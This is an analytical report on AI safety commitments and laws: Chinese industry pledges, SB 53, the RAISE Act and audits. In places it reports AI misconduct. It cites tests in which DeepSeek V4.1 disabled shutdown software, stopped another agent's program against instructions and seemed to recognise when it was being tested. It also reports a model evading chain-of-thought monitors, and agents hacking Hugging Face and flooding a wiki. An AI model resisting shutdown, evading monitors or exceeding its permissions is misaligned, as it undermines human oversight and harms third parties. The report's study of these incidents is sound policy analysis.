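On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body. The alliance is a close partner of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry. The signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, which studies and promotes AI safety in China.

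The companies pledged to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data, secure their software and hardware, become more transparent and open to outside oversight, and advance research on frontier safety. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these pledges with the Seoul commitments and finds similar and sometimes identical language.

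| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe risks | Included | Included |
| Transparency about capabilities and limitations | Included | Included |
| Internal responsibility for safety | Roles and resources | Dedicated safety teams |
| Thresholds, and action when a model reaches one | Central to the text | No comparable requirement |
| Publication of a framework | By the Paris summit | Not among the pledges |
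| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive |
| Open-source models | No specific line | A specific line on safety measures |

The main omission is thresholds, the part of the Seoul text that can stop a release. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and might have found red lines too restrictive. A less charitable explanation is that the drafters copied the parts that were least burdensome for companies. Either would explain the omission, so we can't tell from the text which is right.

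The Chinese pledge may still carry more weight at home than the Seoul commitments do. The alliance's working groups helped draft an earlier industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer writes that it became a basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has reason to treat a voluntary pledge as a sign of coming regulation.

CAICT also followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the data they used in evaluations. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it encouraged companies to share their methods. By July, CAICT and the alliance had published brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found these fairly generic and uninformative about what any particular company did. Official monitoring of the Chinese pledge therefore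 told the public little. The Seoul commitments had no official monitor, but several public trackers followed them.

The alliance and CAICT renewed the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. They kept the first five pledges unchanged and widened the sixth from research to preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk settings, but did not define those risks. A new seventh pledge commits companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety. These changes broaden the commitments but do not make compliance much easier to check.

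Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek took part in the renewal. Concordia AI reports that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joined the original 17 on the official website, which would make 22. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that some important companies, including DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Both could be right if the earlier names stayed on the website without those companies signing again. In that case, DeepSeek would still be bound by the 2024 text but would not have accepted the additions.

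### What Chinese developers have disclosed

There is now a release-by-release count of safety disclosures for Chinese developers, but there seems to be none for Western developers. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

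These figures are a poor measure of whether Chinese companies kept their promises, because the count begins almost four years before the Chinese commitments and averages 95 models per company, most of which cannot have been near the frontier. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. The share of models with published dangerous-capability evaluations is probably lower than 3.6%, since a safety result need not concern weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A useful comparison with American companies would require counting their releases in the same way, starting from the date of each company's promise.

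The nine companies include Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba an F for risk assessment, a category that covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, but it found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. 01.AI appears in neither the index nor the SemiAnalysis count, so the main evidence about it is its lack of a framework.

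Outsiders have supplied some of the information DeepSeek left out. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned of imminent shutdown. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

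Fangcun also found that the model improved on earlier DeepSeek V4 models, including in a blackmail scenario, so DeepSeek may have worked on some of these problems. The group used only public access and took no money from DeepSeek. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The study shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about an undocumented model, but not whether its developer ran similar tests or knew about the results before release.

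### What companies tell the state

A Chinese company can say nothing publicly about its safety practices and still report to officials. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Since July 2026, platforms that host companion-style chatbots with over 100,000 monthly users have had to submit a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

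These duties only partly overlap with what a safety framework covers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese regulators as focused on content and Chinese laboratories as treating safety largely as a compliance obligation. A model could pass a thorough check for forbidden political content without anyone testing whether it could help design a pathogen.

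CAICT's tests come closer to the dangers that frameworks cover. In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT has found high risks in its tests but kept most of the models anonymous. The public can learn from such results that a problem is common, but not which company has it. CAICT's published benchmark results also became narrower in scope during 2025. Ding reports in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that one update covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact.

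Official attention has since moved towards severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version of a national governance framework, written by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, contains more on catastrophic risks and open-source models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes a new TC260 working group on AI safety, whose chair called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting in March 2026. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

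The Seoul text encourages companies to share with governments what they withhold from the public, and private reporting could satisfy that part. But the companies also promised to publish a framework, and Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI are still breaking that promise, however much they have told their ministry.

### Safety work without a corporate promise

Some Chinese organisations do safety work that no published company policy requires. A tracker that looks only for broken promises would miss it.

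The most developed example comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute whose director chairs the TC260 working group. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. Each has a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer may deploy a model routinely, with continued monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

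The laboratory then evaluated 18 leading Chinese and foreign models, partly with testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, and placed all of them in the green or yellow zone. The results give the public some evidence about models whose developers published little. But the framework is a guideline for other developers, so DeepSeek or Alibaba can ignore it without breaking a promise. And if a model already on the market had crossed a red line, the laboratory would have found out too late to prevent its release.

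Z.ai went further with its own model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and worked with vetted security partners during the delay.

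Z.ai delayed a release because it recognised a dangerous ability in the model, which is roughly what a framework would have required. Because it had no framework, nobody outside the company could know which score had triggered the delay or which result would have prolonged it. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict who may use their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. A company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. A two-week delay would have been enough to fix a minor weakness or give some defenders a head start, but not to make the model's hacking ability safe for every later user.

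The same company also showed how easily a model can be released without documentation. People were already using Ox Alpha, a popular anonymous model, when Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Outsiders could not have matched a model card to Ox Alpha without knowing who had made it.

Other firms without a framework have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI's briefings from October 2026 cover a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from exploiting flaws in how training rewards them. DeepSeek's work also improves its product, so the company would have reason to do it even if it cared little about severe risks.

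Chinese research on frontier safety is also growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 57 Chinese papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Two months give only a rough trend, and most of the research groups are at universities, so the figures are weak evidence of what companies do before a release.

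### Comparing models instead of promises

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids the problem of unequal promises by testing the models themselves. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It scored their models' capabilities and safety on existing benchmarks and tracked a risk index in each of four areas. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

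Risk trends differed among developers in the same country. In the United States, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk, while the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok rose sharply. In China, the risk of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in the first three categories, while the biology risk of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply.

xAI published a framework in August 2025, but its models were getting riskier on one measure, while three Chinese developers without frameworks were improving on three measures. This makes it harder to judge a developer by its documents. The comparison is loose, because xAI's framework was too new to have had much effect on the models in the report, and benchmarks miss much of what a framework should govern, such as the security of model weights.

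Weak safeguards were common everywhere. On one biology benchmark, only 40% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, and on another only 15% did. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall but did worse on biology, where failure could be especially harmful.

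In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform behind the indices in July, so the new figures may not be comparable with those from 2025. Concordia AI also helped write Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and has an interest in that framework being influential, but its results are unfavorable to Chinese developers.

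### Mistral and the pairs in South Korea and the Emirates

Mistral works under the European Union's AI rules, among the most demanding in the world, and still came last in the index. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance". It found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down frontier risks and had set out no strategy for controlling them. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F overall and a D- for sharing information, although they operate under very different political systems. Other things they have in common, such as releasing open weights and trailing the strongest closed models, may matter more than those systems.

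Naver published a framework, but Samsung, the other South Korean signatory of the Seoul commitments, did not. G42 published one, but TII, the other Emirati signatory, did not. National politics cannot explain these differences, since each pair is from the same country.

Outside help might explain the Emirati case, since SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Another possible explanation is that TII, a research institute with government funding, may have fewer foreign customers to reassure. Both explanations are guesses, and they concern only why G42 wrote a framework. The index covers none of these four developers, so it offers no evidence on whether G42 tests its models more carefully than TII.

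### Regime, resources, the frontier and scrutiny

| Country | Seoul signatories | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

There is some evidence that political regime explains the difference between countries. Among the signatories, 82% of American companies published a framework, compared with 50% of those in other democracies and 20% of those in China and the Emirates. None of the three Chinese signatories did. If country made no difference, three signatories picked at random would all be among the eight without a framework about one time in 20. The Chinese result is therefore suggestive, but anyone who tries enough ways of grouping 20 companies will find one that looks this unusual by chance. American companies also have other advantages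 that could explain the difference, including being close to METR, which invented the framework, and to the journalists who ask about it.

A company's wealth explains little about whether it publishes a framework. Magic, a small start-up, wrote one, but Samsung and IBM, which could easily have afforded to, did not. In the index, Z.ai scored almost exactly the same as Alibaba, a far larger company. Resources may matter more for testing, which needs staff and computing power. Graylin and colleagues report that limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing.

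A developer's distance from the frontier explains its conduct better than it explains what the developer publishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the strongest models and lead the index, and Z.ai delayed a release when its model approached American ones at hacking. A company whose models are far from dangerous has less reason to withhold them. But Naver, Cohere and G42 published frameworks without being at the frontier, and xAI scored badly despite being close to it.

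Scrutiny is the hardest to assess, because a company can attract attention without coming under pressure. DeepSeek is among the most closely watched AI companies in the world, yet it disclosed little and did not immediately respond to questions about Fangcun's findings. Z.ai has more formal links abroad. It signed the Seoul commitments, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The US government's centre for AI standards and testing has also published an assessment of the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model (CAISI, 2026). Even so, Z.ai scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, and it earned credit just for answering the survey.

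World-polity theory predicts that organisations in very different countries will adopt similar texts and then behave differently. The texts are similar: the Chinese pledge borrows phrases from the Seoul commitments, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines resemble Western thresholds. Practice varies widely, as the theory predicts, but so does the adoption of company frameworks, which the theory explains less well. A defender of the theory could answer that companies copy whatever wins approval from the audience they depend on, which for a Chinese developer is mainly the state.

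That answer needs to be tested, because it could be used to excuse almost any result. If state approval is what counts, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others should publish frameworks with thresholds within months of any request from the Chinese government. SemiAnalysis could then repeat its count to see whether more of their models were released with test results or only with longer policies.

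## What binding law and outside audits change

California can now take a large AI developer to court for breaking its own safety framework. New York will have a similar power from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. All three states still let companies write their own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to California's law by publishing a second document for the regulator, with weaker promises on some important points than in its existing framework.

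### How California made the promise a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under the law's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

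The law requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. It does not prescribe any particular threshold, test or safeguard. One subject is the use of outside assessors. A company could probably satisfy that item by writing that it sometimes consults experts, much as it could meet the Seoul promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part.

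SB 53 sets much firmer rules on timing than the Seoul commitments. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or at the same time as it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A delay like the 42 days between Grok 4 and its model card would now be illegal for a company the law covers. The duty also applies to a release called a "preview", because deployment means making the model available to a third party for use. However, the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company that releases an "experimental" version to collect feedback might try to rely on that exclusion. Each company also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so disputes like the one over Google's Deep Think upgrade could recur.

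A company may still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of these rules, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation in under half an hour. A lawsuit could hurt more than the fine, because it might force a company to hand over internal documents and explain its decisions in court.

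*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check those disclosures. This evidence is meant to support better rules later. But the checking is less developed. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but SB 53 gives it no routine power to inspect a company's records or test its models.

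### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act uses the same language as California's law for the contents of a framework and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. However, it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting and publication rules. That power may matter more than the fines, since the office could require details that companies now leave out.

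New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version also required outside audits, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

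Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. Its governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this type. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the broader approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks.

In the European Union, the AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets them. The duties began to apply in August 2025 and, under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

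| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; new state office for some filings | European Commission |
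| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European system is harder for the public to follow. OpenAI calls the document it publishes for the Code a summary of its Safety and Security Framework, so European officials may hold the company to a fuller text that the public cannot read.

### A second document for the regulator

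Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when it passed. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy.

The two documents differed most on what happens when a model becomes dangerous. In the voluntary policy then in force, Anthropic promised to pause training of equally capable models if it could not secure a model that had reached a threshold. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The difference narrowed in February 2026, but only because Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause from the voluntary policy.

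Gallagher considers this a failure that current laws cannot address. Even if Anthropic had used its stronger voluntary policy as its legal framework, it could still have removed the commitment, because SB 53 requires only a published justification, which Anthropic gave. But the policy would have bound the company between revisions. For the first eight weeks of 2026, California could have sued Anthropic if it had failed to pause when the policy required it to.

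OpenAI published its legal document on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the new document as applying relevant parts of the framework to specific legal obligations. The two documents can be compared directly on hacking because their definitions of the highest level are almost the same.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* specifies no particular action for the equivalent level, tier 3. In it, OpenAI promises to keep the remaining risk within "acceptable levels" and not to deploy a model that exceeds them. It also says it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable, which implies that it would otherwise stop. But an outsider would find it very hard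 to show that OpenAI had judged a risk unacceptable and continued development anyway.

In other ways the legal document is broader. It uses California's definition of a catastrophe, which covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, and it adds loss of control and harmful manipulation as categories. Companies also have a reasonable argument for keeping two documents. Legal definitions may not match the way their safety teams work, and a company that faces a fine for every missed goal will set easier goals, while a separate voluntary policy leaves room for more ambitious ones.

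In February, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Since May, OpenAI has named a separate document, the governance framework, as its framework under California law, so a similar breach would be harder, though not impossible, to turn into a legal case. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies to voluntary documents, so a company that advertised a strict policy and ignored it could still face legal action.

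### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI assigned no risk tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published the governance framework containing those tiers before all three releases.

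In the framework, OpenAI does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model, and it writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But it also writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it documents the results in a report that serves as its transparency report under California's SB 53. That law requires the company to publish a summary of those assessments and their results. If OpenAI decided which tier a model belonged to, that decision was a result and belonged in the summary.

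How much the omission matters depends on the category.

| Category | Tiers in the governance framework | What outsiders could learn about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three | Rated "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, which corresponds closely to tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three, focused on biology and chemistry | Results of the Preparedness Framework's tests for biology and chemistry |
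| Loss of control | Three, described as mostly exploratory | Results of alignment tests, without an overall rating |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No tier existed for OpenAI to assign |

For hacking, the missing tier is close to a labelling error, because a reader can work out which tier applies. OpenAI published a lot about hacking and biology, so Nolan and Forlini go too far when they write that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories. OpenAI also says only that it tailors its measures to the model, whereas Nolan and Forlini describe the framework as assigning each tier its own safeguards.

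The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating, and the published results do not settle which tier applies. A tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. That falls short of reliable evasion, but the model was highly capable in other respects. In the system card, OpenAI also acknowledged that it is important to develop ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Somebody had to judge which tier this evidence supported, and OpenAI did not publish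 a judgement.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on the most serious risks and that the governance framework explained how its practices aligned with the rules. This answers the complaint about hacking fairly well, but not the one about loss of control, a risk that appears in the governance framework and has no rating in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could best defend itself by arguing that its alignment results are the required summary and that it does not have to assign the model a tier because the tiers are exploratory. A court might accept that. But if OpenAI never assessed the model against the tiers, it probably failed to follow its framework, and if it did assess the model, it probably failed to report the result.

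Even if the Midas Project is right, the fine would be at most $3 million, assuming one violation for each release. SB 53 permits OpenAI to avoid the problem in future either by adding a short table to each system card or by deleting the loss-of-control tiers and publishing its reasons.

### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

At the end of September, about two weeks after the complaint, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, which demands information but does not accuse the company of anything. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and not of the missing tiers. The department added that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. Duball's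 *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

SB 53 may be of little use in the Hugging Face case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The incident fell outside the law because of how it defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Because the break-in happened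 during a hacking test, a regulator would have to argue that OpenAI's agents had deceived the company and that the test was not designed to elicit deception.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This looks like support for stricter rules from a company that would have to follow them, but the request came after the hack had embarrassed OpenAI. Its later response to a specific amendment would be better evidence of whether it supports stricter rules.

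Another case came to light on 4 September 2026, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

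OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule. As far as is known, the posts hurt nobody, so the incident seems to fall outside California's definition. The Next Web points out that it also does not fit neatly into the European code's categories of security breach or serious harm. In its governance framework, OpenAI had promised to consider whether outside disclosure was "advisable" when no law required it, so it could have kept that promise by considering disclosure and deciding against it.

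Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, in addition to the general tendencies of its models. OpenAI promised a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators. Reporting incidents separately is useful because a system card describes how a model behaved in tests before release, while an incident report describes what it did to somebody. But a reporting standard written by OpenAI would have the same weakness as its safety frameworks, since the company would choose which incidents count. An adequate standard would at least have required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode before outsiders found it.

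### What an outside review could settle

A compliance review would answer some of the questions that outsiders cannot, because the reviewer could read internal documents, including those that would settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Homewood and colleagues, who proposed such reviews in 2025, say a company must decide who does the review, what the reviewers may see, how they judge compliance, when they do it, how much the public learns and what happens if they find a breach. The proposal includes several versions, from minimalist to comprehensive, so that companies can start before anyone has agreed on a standard method.

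Few companies have made much progress on outside audits. In the version of its policy that applied until February 2026, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and promises to assess the framework itself at least every 12 months. If it finds that it has not followed the framework, it promises to draw up a plan to correct this, but only for the European code. Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found outside assessments of compliance still limited. This supports the prediction that developers accept scrutiny of their documents more readily than scrutiny of their conduct.

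From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo an annual audit consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Commentators describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring write that auditors will examine the risks of models and the safeguards against them, while the NYU Stern Center writes that they will check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor who only checked compliance could approve a company whose safeguards did not work.

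Auditors' independence will be difficult to secure. Illinois prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The pool of experts is also small, and people in it move between employers. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives companies' reports. They moved after finishing the work, and this is no evidence of bias in it, but it does show how often a future auditor might be reviewing a former colleague or a possible employer.

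Reviews also take money and staff time, and the people best able to answer a reviewer's questions are often running the next round of tests. Companies with over $500 million in revenue can afford the reviews, but a developer that risked only a single $1 million fine for skipping one might find the fine cheaper.

Secrecy is harder to deal with than cost. A useful review requires access to security details, dangerous test results and unreleased models, and each person given access could leak them. Illinois therefore asks companies to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. California lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, though they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. It also exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the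 state will report on incidents each year, but only with anonymous, combined figures, so the public may learn that several models deceived their developers but not whose models they were.

A confidential report to a regulator with the expertise to understand it would solve part of the problem. A public list that marks each major commitment as followed, not followed or impossible to determine, and leaves out the sensitive evidence, would also help. Companies could not easily object that such a list would help thieves.

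### Employees as witnesses

Employees can sometimes see a breach without an audit. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, or use a contract to prevent such reports. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

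Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and senior officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. These rules would help someone like the ethics worker who told Ali and colleagues that he had quit partly because he lacked such protection, but only if his work concerned catastrophic risk.

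Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still protects them if they report a violation of SB 53. The new protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or watchdogs, so the trackers will rarely benefit from them directly. An employee can report a breach of the company's legal framework as a violation of the law, but if the company breaks only its separate voluntary policy, the employee would have to show that the breach also created a serious danger or made a public statement misleading.

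Illinois goes further on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But state officials can make employees less willing to speak. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama's attorney general demanded the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, as part of a consumer-protection investigation prompted by the Hugging Face incident. Those names could help investigators find witnesses and establish what managers knew, but someone who used an internal channel in confidence might not have done so if they had expected a state government to get their name.

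### Full compliance with a weak text

Problems can remain even when a company does everything it has promised, as with harmful manipulation. After dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI included manipulation as one of the four categories in its governance framework. But it defined no tiers for manipulation, described its approach as "exploratory" and argued that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it.

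OpenAI may be right to rely on monitoring after release, since an influence campaign is easier to recognise from thousands of accounts than from one conversation in a laboratory. But if it released a model that was extremely good at manipulating voters, an auditor would confirm that OpenAI had monitored the model after release and report full compliance. No earlier test would have warned anyone, because the framework did not require one. This would be an example of the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

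Legal penalties can widen this kind of gap while closing the one between policy and practice. A company can avoid a fine for breaking a promise by keeping the promise or by making it vaguer. Gallagher similarly argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because it designed the framework to make passing easy. Gallagher is a critic, and no published audit has tested this claim.

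Gallagher's preferred remedy comes from accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to American companies, so the companies do not set their own. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. However, accounting standards concern things that companies can count, and nobody can yet measure nearly as precisely the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

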